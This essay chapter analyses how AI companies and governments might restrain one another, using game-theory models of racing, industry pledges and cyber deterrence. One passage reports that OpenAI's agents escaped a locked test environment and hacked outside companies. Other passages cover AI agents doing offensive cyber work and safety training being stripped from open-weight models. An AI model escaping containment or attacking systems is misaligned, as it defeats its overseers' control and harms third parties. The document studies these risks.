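Companies run most of the leading AI projects, so they might be able to restrain one another where governments can't or won't. They can put commercial pressure on each other, and they can slow down in the hope that a rival who fears the same disaster will do the same. They have no military force, and sabotaging a competitor's computers would be a crime.

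### What one company can do to another

The simplest way for an AI company to restrain a rival is to stop selling to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this twice in the summer of 2025. In June, after reports that OpenAI was buying the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. It later cut off OpenAI, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. WIRED reported that Anthropic would still let OpenAI run benchmarks and safety tests. Neither move did much damage. Windsurf steered its customers towards Google's models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week after WIRED's report.

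A company can also hire a rival's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI that summer and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so an employer can do little to keep its staff except pay them more.

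Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he uses recruitment to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have done so. He gives no figures, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants a job has a reason to praise whatever the employer is proud of.

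AI companies can sue one another, but lawsuits are slow. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's engineers to obtain its trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version.

Some companies accuse rivals of copying them by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation costs far less than developing the stronger model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could close the accounts, but the three companies already had the answers.

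### The lesson of software patents

The software industry has long relied on a similar kind of deterrence. Two firms that both sell software probably infringe some of each other's patents, so each can answer a lawsuit with one of its own. Suppose Harrow, the accounting firm from the opening example, could win $5 million by suing Linden over a patent, and each suit costs each side $1 million in legal fees. If Linden sues back and also wins $5 million, Harrow ends up $2 million worse off, so it leaves Linden alone. A third firm that owns one patent and sells nothing would still sue and gain $4 million, because Linden would have nothing to sue it for, however many patents Linden owned.

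Companies have spent heavily on patents to deter lawsuits, and on settlements with patent holders they could not deter. Google agreed in 2011 to buy the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion, largely to get about 17,000 patents to defend its Android system against competitors such as Apple and Microsoft. In 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry paid $612.5 million to settle with NTP, which held patents but made no products that a countersuit could target.

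A firm's ability to countersue over its own patents doesn't reliably deter patent lawsuits, even between firms that sell products. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that such firms had brought most of the patent lawsuits filed between 2007 and 2011, while firms without products had brought about a fifth. Apple and Samsung fought over phone designs for seven years. The lawsuit counts omit those that a rival's patents prevented, just as counts of nuclear crises omit the crises that deterrence prevented.

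Like Harrow and Linden, Anthropic and OpenAI each have customers, staff and a reputation that the other can target. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation are closer to the firm that sells nothing. They have products, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it had no lawful business with them to cut off. A company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download is also hard to punish, because its users don't depend on a service that a rival could disrupt.

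### The government's rungs

Anthropic then turned to governments. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Amodei called in the summer of 2026 for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he has also backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

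Governments can restrain AI companies in ways that competitors cannot. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. None of the commercial moves of 2025 and early 2026 took a rival's leading model off the market for even a day. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June 2026 executive order had asked companies for early access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

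The government therefore has escalation dominance over the companies in its territory, because a company would expect to do worse by defying the order than by complying. A company can try to use that power against a rival by complaining to the government, but, like Linden with the competition regulator, it can't control what happens next. Once the government has withdrawn the rival's models, it could also withdraw those of the company that complained.

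Governments also have rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who would achieve the most growth by cooperating, but in the model they sabotage each other instead. Companies that persuade their governments to treat a commercial race as a national one may invite the threats of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would make official policy.

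### A disaster that both sides share

Fear of causing a catastrophe could still lead companies to hold back from a reckless release. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025) argues that a bigger potential catastrophe does not make competitors more careful when it would hit all of them equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose two developers are close to building artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it wins a prize worth *V*. With probability *q* the system escapes control and causes a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Leave aside the cost of deployment for now. A developer that goes first can expect

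(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*.

If the rival goes first, the developer gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so its expected payoff is −*qD*. Going first is better by (1 − *q*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A developer that is sure its rival will deploy therefore gains nothing from caution, however terrible the disaster would be.

If the rival would wait, the developer instead compares the value of going first, (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, with the value of a world in which nobody has deployed yet. If *V* is 100, *q* is 10 percent and waiting is worth 40, going first is worth 90 − 0.1*D*, which is less than 40 when *D* is above 500.

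| Size of disaster | Going first | Rival goes first | Both wait | Best move if the rival will deploy | Best move if the rival would wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −10 | 40 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 500 | 40 | −50 | 40 | Deploy | Either |
| 1,000 | −10 | −100 | 40 | Deploy | Wait |
| 10,000 | −910 | −1,000 | 40 | Deploy | Wait |

In the last two rows, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and shows that it grows with the size of the disaster. If the example includes a deployment cost of 9, a developer that fears being beaten will deploy for any prize above 10, whether *D* is 1,000 or 10,000. A developer that judged the deployment on its own merits would want a prize of at least 121 when *D* is 1,000, and at least 1,121 when *D* is 10,000.

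Nuclear deterrence works differently from restraint between AI companies because a state is safe if neither it nor its rival strikes first. In Tan's version of that standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize a state would need before it risked a first strike. An AI developer that waits doesn't get that safety if its rival goes ahead.

Good intentions can make the race worse. If a developer believes that its own system has a 5 percent chance of disaster and its rival's has 10 percent, then with *D* at 1,000 the advantage of going first rises from 90 to 145, and it grows with *D*. The developer most afraid of a catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason to hurry, provided it trusts itself more than its competitors. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

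The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. Tan's game ends when one side deploys, but companies keep releasing models, and each release may add its own risk. If the rival's system and a second system each carry an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, releasing the second raises the total to 19 percent. The second developer then bears an extra 9 percent of *D*, which doesn't cancel. A company that causes an accident also bears losses that its competitors don't, through lost customers or lawsuits.

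Tan would increase these private costs by requiring developers to put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed a system that independent experts had not certified. In the example, a developer sure that its rival will deploy would hold back only if a disaster would cost it another 900 that its rival would not have to pay. Tan calculates that the private penalty would have to be twice *D* to make the developer as careful as society would want, and accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. The alternative is to share the prize, but with the deployment cost included and *D* at 1,000, the loser of the race would have to receive about 48 percent of it. Companies racing for a market are unlikely to offer each other that much.

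### When restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*, which represents the risk of disaster. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 10. Each country has an even chance of coming first if both choose the same pace, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has only a 20 percent chance. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

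| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 55 | 28 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 82 − *c* | 55 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 27 whatever *c* is, which is Tan's cancellation again. But if the rival holds back, holding back is better as soon as *c* is above 27. In general, mutual restraint is stable when *c* exceeds

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is the chance that a country holding back beats one that accelerates. Mutual racing remains stable too. Tan explains the difference between the two papers by timing: Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan describes developers already in one, who take it for granted that the rival is speeding up.

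The choice then depends on what each side believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back gains *c* − 27 if the rival does the same and loses 27 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile when *p* × *c* is greater than 27. With a shared cost of 54, *p* must be more than 50 percent, but with a cost of 270 it only has to be more than 10 percent. A bigger disaster is therefore a stronger deterrent, unless a side is certain that its rival will race.

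This is why it matters whether people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the dilemma with a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and getting them first takes 2 from the opponent. Each side builds, and both end up 1 worse off. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only when *c* is below 27. Above that, the two sides have a problem of trust, which inspections and reliable promises can help solve.

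Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies always race if the risk is low and always hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

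The risk needed before companies would agree to slow down is worryingly high. Suppose that two equally advanced companies' profits grow 20 percent a year if both go at full speed and 10 percent if both keep pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the two together earn more by slowing down only when the average risk from racing is above about 10 percent a year. At 9 percent, both would rather race, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The threshold is this high because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to slow down.

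In the same model, a company that is behind can race to catch up without adding any risk, because the danger comes from the leader. The leader can pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. A company with a clear lead can therefore do some good by slowing down alone. When the two are close, a leader that pauses loses its place sooner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states rather than companies and also finds racing most likely between near-equals. It adds a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake by cutting corners on safety.

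### From promises to appeals

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in 2023, when its safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The new policy described delaying development if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Kaplan's argument is what one would expect from a company that is sure its rival will deploy, and the policy's exception covers the case in which Fudenberg and Koh expect a pause to do the most good.

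In July the industry had what Tan would call a warning shot, a disaster too small to be a catastrophe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Tan predicts that such an event won't slow a race by itself, because it only makes people raise their estimate of *D*. OpenAI did pause some of its training, but the accident had also harmed OpenAI in a way that it hadn't harmed its competitors. About six weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at about the same time that no laboratory could responsibly keep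 scaling at full speed "for much longer".

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. Anthropic's employees were the most eager to sign. The signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing committed nobody to anything, so the statement is better evidence of what the staff believed than of what their employers would do.

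| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did.

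Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In these replies, no one named a speed that a company would not exceed.

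The rivals matched each other only on the least demanding step, giving outside evaluators access, but it could still be the most useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back is harder when a company can develop an AI model in secret before releasing it, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Evaluators who could see unreleased models would make cheating harder to hide. In October Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, though it can require narrow redactions in what they publish. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have valuable secrets to protect. Evaluators also report mainly on safety, so a rival may learn little about how fast the company is progressing.

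### Who would enforce a slower pace

Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown within weeks of the promise to slow down together, and that Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

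Trump told the audience that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. This is Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything. A government that believes this has little reason to let its companies slow down, and the companies can't easily agree to do so without its help, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce may break competition law. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were sued after agreeing not to recruit one another's engineers, and in 2015 they paid $415 million to settle the employees' claims. AI companies now use this kind of recruiting to put pressure on each other.

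Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of calls for a general slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, who runs it, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown would help Anthropic keep its lead, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. He may be sincere, since a pause by the leading company would reduce the risk most. But a rival that doubts his sincerity will put a low value on *p*, the chance that others will hold back, and keep racing.

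In November, Amodei responded by asking for legislation. His second essay proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. A law would give each company a reason to believe that its American competitors were holding back too. Because it would not bind companies in China, his plan also calls for tighter export controls and an agreement with Beijing.

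## Software attacks and non-state actors

Laws and treaties can restrain AI companies and governments because everyone knows who they are and what they own. The victim of a software attack often doesn't know who the attacker is or what they own. Kahn's escalation ladder includes violence through hidden channels at rung 8. But the ladder is useful only if both sides agree on the order of the rungs, know who made the last move, can show each other what they could do next, and have something they would hate to lose. Software weakens all of these conditions, and many non-state actors have little to lose.

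### One intrusion, several possible rungs

In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers had shown little interest in secrets a spy would want, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt the networks in a crisis or war. Beijing denied the accusation. The same access can be used for spying now and sabotage later, so it is hard to tell how far the intruder has escalated. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, list four things an intrusion might mean: spying, preparation for a later attack, a warning, or an attack about to begin. A government that mistakes spying for an imminent attack may escalate against a rival that thinks it has done nothing unusual.

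The two sides may also disagree about whether an attack's place on the escalation ladder depends on the weapon or the damage. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. If governments share this view, a computer virus that blacks out a city is on a lower rung than a missile that does the same, which gives an attacker a reason to choose the virus.

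### A weapon shown is often a weapon spent

Demonstrating a cyber weapon usually shows the victim which flaw to fix, whereas a government that tests a missile in public still has the design, the factory and its other missiles. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, relied on four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not known about, and Microsoft fixed them after researchers found the worm in 2010.

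Suppose a state wants to deter an act worth 10 units to its rival by threatening a cyberattack that would do 40 units of damage. The threat works only if the rival thinks the attack has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. If the state keeps its weapon secret, the rival may think there is only a 20 percent chance that it exists, which is too low. If the state reveals enough to prove that the weapon exists, and the rival then has an 80 percent chance of fixing the vulnerability in time, the attack's chance of success is again only 20 percent, so the threat fails and the state will probably lose the weapon.

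A weapon that its owner can no longer rely on may still be useful to others. In April 2017 the US National Security Agency lost control of who could escalate with some of its hacking tools when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the most dangerous flaw the tools exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. North Korean hackers exploited the flaw in May in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Russian military hackers exploited it in June in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

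### Working out who did it

Deterrence by punishment also requires the victim to find the attacker. An attacker who gains 10 from an attack and would lose 40 if punished should hold back only if the chance of punishment exceeds 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. To punish the attacker, the victim has to notice the attack, identify the right attacker and decide to retaliate. If these three steps are independent, the chance of punishment is the product of their probabilities.

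| Victim notices | Victim identifies the right attacker | Victim retaliates | Chance of punishment | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 100% | 72% | Yes |
| 60% | 70% | 100% | 42% | Yes |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% | No |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 19% | No |

Being able to trace an attack doesn't make up for being unlikely to respond to it, and governments in exercises have often hesitated. In one exercise, described in a report on Republic of Agora (2025), a website that reposts think-tank research, American players faced attacks that might have come from China or Russia. Doubt about the attacker kept them from striking back quickly, and one participant described the situation as "hurry up and wait". In seven games described by Predd and colleagues, played between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks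 on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond usefully.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky showed in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) that better detection does not always help the defender. In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, who sees unreliable evidence and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Some improvements, such as reducing false alarms, always strengthen deterrence. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it, and so can seeking too much certainty.

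In a simplified example, two neighbours, North and South, attack a country. The country gains 10 by punishing the guilty neighbour and loses 20 by punishing the innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is more than two-thirds sure who is responsible. South launches 10 attacks a year whatever happens and disguises them as North's. North launches 10 attacks a year that it considers worth any punishment. It could launch many more that are worth 10 each, but it would lose 40 if punished.

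At first the country detects half of North's attacks and a fifth of South's, and every attack it detects appears to come from North. If North launches only its 10 most valuable attacks, the country detects 5 of them, along with 2 of South's. North is responsible for 71 percent of the detected attacks, so the country retaliates. Each extra attack by North would then carry a 50 percent chance of punishment, which is more than enough to deter North.

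Now the country buys better sensors, which catch 6 in 10 Northern attacks and 4 in 10 Southern ones. The evidence against North is right only 60 percent of the time, so the country stops retaliating. North notices and attacks more, until it is guilty often enough for the country to start retaliating again, at about 13 attacks a year, up from 10.

Suppose the country instead keeps the old sensors and acquires a laboratory test that proves North's guilt in 2 of the 5 Northern attacks it detects. The country punishes those two. The remaining evidence covers 3 Northern attacks and 2 Southern ones, which is too weak to act on. Before the test existed, the country acted on decent evidence because it could get nothing better. North's chance of punishment therefore falls from 50 to 20 percent. Because that is below 25 percent, North again increases its attacks to about 13 a year.

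Baliga and his colleagues found that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating. In the example with the new sensors, a binding promise to punish North when the evidence is 60 percent certain would keep North at 10 attacks. But the country would punish North for South's attacks four times in ten, and its leaders would have to keep the promise even when they would rather not.

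### Two readings of the cyber record

States have attacked one another with software for more than two decades without starting a war over it. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, a 2019 article by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, argues that cyber operations seldom lead to escalation because they are weak. A state that wants to retaliate with software may not have a suitable weapon ready, because access to a particular network can take months or years to prepare. The effects are uncertain and usually limited, and a state that uses its access loses it as a source of intelligence. Governments also rarely think a cyberattack has hurt them enough to justify a military reply.

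In 2018, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness reported that only 11 of the 192 cyber operations they counted between rival states from 2000 to 2014 had produced even a temporary concession. Their count might miss secret operations that worked, since a government that gave way quietly would not announce it.

Other writers start from the same facts but stress the number of attacks. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states compete constantly in cyberspace below the threshold of war, and that this can shift the balance of power without any single dramatic act. Much of this competition fits the stability–instability paradox, which predicts frequent conflict at lower levels when conflict at the highest level is too dangerous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as becoming more intense and widespread within cyberspace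 but not yet escalating beyond it. Israel came close to an exception in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

The readings are compatible, since weak weapons can be attractive precisely because they carry little risk of war. They differ on whether the attacks replace something worse. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off an air strike at the last moment. American forces attacked Iranian military computers instead. Iran did not respond with force at the time, so the software attack seems to have helped calm the crisis. Three months later drones and missiles struck Saudi Arabia's most important oil-processing plant, and the United States blamed Iran. Nobody can say whether the cancelled air strike would have prevented that attack or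 brought it forward.

Fischerkeller (2022), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warned against relying on cyber operations as a safe way out of a crisis. He pointed out that nobody had experience using them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and that academic research gave no reason to be confident they would calm one. An operation intended as a gentle alternative might escalate the crisis instead. The evidence that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation comes mostly from quieter times, when a government that found an intruder had time to wait and investigate.

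### What players do in war games

Successful deterrence leaves no attack to observe, so Booth and Reddie built a war game, Tantalus, to observe deterrence directly. Each player chooses an action, hears any threats from the other players, and may then change the plan before carrying it out. If a player drops a planned attack after a threat, that counts as successful deterrence. The data cover 394 games and 1,090 players.

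Players planning a cyberattack backed down when threatened as often as players planning a conventional attack. Threats to retaliate by cyberattack worked less well than nuclear threats. Surprisingly, players made far fewer threats when they expected cyberattacks than when they expected physical ones, as if hacking had to be accepted. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

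The game supports that conclusion only in part, because its players could easily threaten the person across the table, whereas a real government often doesn't know whom to threaten. But experienced officials describe a similar neglect. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) reports that four former NSA directors agreed in March that the United States had not achieved deterrence in cyberspace. Several said the country had never concretely defined what deterrence there would mean.

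Older war games suggest restraint in the use of cyberattacks. Schneider reviewed six that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 with senior officials and experts. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and they were reluctant to retaliate even for damaging cyberattacks on their own country.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise, held in six sessions in 2025. Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's national security cabinet. In the scenario, American spies learn that China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws automatically. As the system repairs Chinese networks, the United States starts losing the access to them that it had built up over years. Within a week, cyberattacks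 hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan's networks fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker might instead be an AI system outside its operators' control or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players wanted to escalate anyway. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system, stealing the model, or using whatever access remained before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". To illustrate, suppose secret access to a rival's network is worth 20 to a state if it uses it now and 50 if the access survives until a war. Waiting is better if the access has more than a 40 percent chance of surviving. An AI system that fixes vulnerabilities quickly can push that chance below 40 percent, so a purely defensive improvement can give the other side a reason to attack.

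The players in Cyber Surprise feared a lasting loss of power, which may explain why they were bolder than those at the Naval War College. They also had no reliable intelligence about LING MAO or about how far comparable American models had come. Predd and colleagues drew lessons about AI that escapes control from 26 games in five scenarios, including this one. Such exercises collect the opinions of people under pressure but, unlike Tantalus, can't measure how much a single change, such as clearer evidence about the attacker, would have altered the decision.

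RAND has since begun playing Breakwater, a game about the contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND uses the game to study when one competitor would attack the other's AI industry, by software or by force, to slow it down, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect players' appetite for risk, and what makes the contest more or less stable. Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja on these questions. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays, so Breakwater can't yet settle them.

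In a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, an AI model played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the American players spread their defences over ten targets while the AI concentrated its attack on West Coast ports. A defender with more resources overall can still be weaker at the target the attacker picks.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea

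The attackers in the Red Sea were easy to identify because they announced what they had done. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its north, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023 and said they would continue until Israel ended its war in Gaza. The United States and Britain started bombing their launchers and weapons stores in January 2024. By January 2025 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors. Most of the big shipping lines had diverted their vessels around Africa. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that oil shipments through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea fell from 8.7 million barrels a day in 2023 to 4 million in the first eight months of 2024.

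The Houthis paused their attacks when a ceasefire began in Gaza in January 2025. In March, after Israel blocked aid to Gaza, they said they would attack Israeli ships again, and President Trump ordered a much heavier air campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in just over seven weeks. US Central Command said in late April that Houthi ballistic missile launches had dropped by 69 percent and drone attacks by 55 percent. The Americans lost seven Reaper drones, which cost about $30 million each, and two fighter jets that went into the sea from an aircraft carrier.

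On 6 May Trump announced a truce mediated by Oman. The Houthis would leave American ships alone, and the United States would stop bombing. The truce did not cover Israel, where a Houthi missile had struck the main airport two days earlier. In July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships within a few days, and the United States did not resume its strikes.

The bombing secured a promise from the Houthis not to attack American ships, which they kept that year. But the United States had set out to reopen the sea route to everyone, and its superior force did not achieve that. The Houthis decided which ships to attack and when to pause, and the pauses followed events in Gaza, including the ceasefire of October 2025, more closely than they followed the bombing.

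In the resolve formula, a side's willingness to run risks depends on what it would lose. The Houthis had already survived years of Saudi-led air strikes and had few factories, ports or power stations left that they would end their campaign to protect. Their own attacks also made them famous across the region. To threaten what they valued most, their control of territory, the Americans or their Yemeni allies would have had to fight on the ground. The United States was stronger at every rung of escalation it was willing to use, but it did not want a ground war, which might have made the difference.

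### What nobody can hold at risk

Bombs could destroy Houthi launchers, but they can't destroy an AI model that has been widely copied. In early 2023 Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not delete those on private computers. Many developers now publish weights on purpose. Once thousands of people have them, a threat to destroy or withdraw the model is no longer credible, and users can remove the safety training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

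A developer that keeps its weights private has more control over how its model is used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude in a scheme to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic could ban that user because Claude ran on its own servers. If the same person had downloaded an equally capable model, only the police could have intervened, and they would first have had to find them.

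Governments lose leverage in the same way. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet in a crisis over AI and cyberattacks. The officials could put pressure on the company that had developed the dangerous model, but this achieved little once a rival published an open-weight model that attackers could use instead. Governments have most influence before the weights are released. After that, they must deter each person who might misuse the model, where the 25 percent condition applies again, or make the targets harder to break into, which works even against an attacker whom nobody can identify.

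### What AI changes

Borghard and Lonergan attributed the limited escalation from cyberattacks so far partly to how slow and difficult the attacks are to prepare. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that most publicly known operations have fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to relieve. If he is right, the past twenty years are a poor guide to the next few, because states could have a suitable cyberweapon ready when they need it far more often.

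AI also increases the number of actors who can carry out cyberattacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people at offensive tasks and reached the conclusion in their title. They add that future tests need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler tests are no longer hard enough for the agents. Success against an undefended test system is therefore weaker evidence that an agent could breach a bank or a power company with a competent security team.

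Attribution gets harder as more groups become capable of an attack, even if the evidence is as good as before. Suppose 10 groups could have carried out an attack and all are equally likely to be guilty. The evidence always fits the guilty group and fits each innocent one 5 percent of the time. A group that fits the evidence is then guilty with a probability of 69 percent, just enough for the country in the earlier example to retaliate. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 100, that probability falls to 17 percent. The victim would need other clues, such as who had a motive, to get back above two-thirds. States could also more plausibly pass off their attacks as the work of amateurs.

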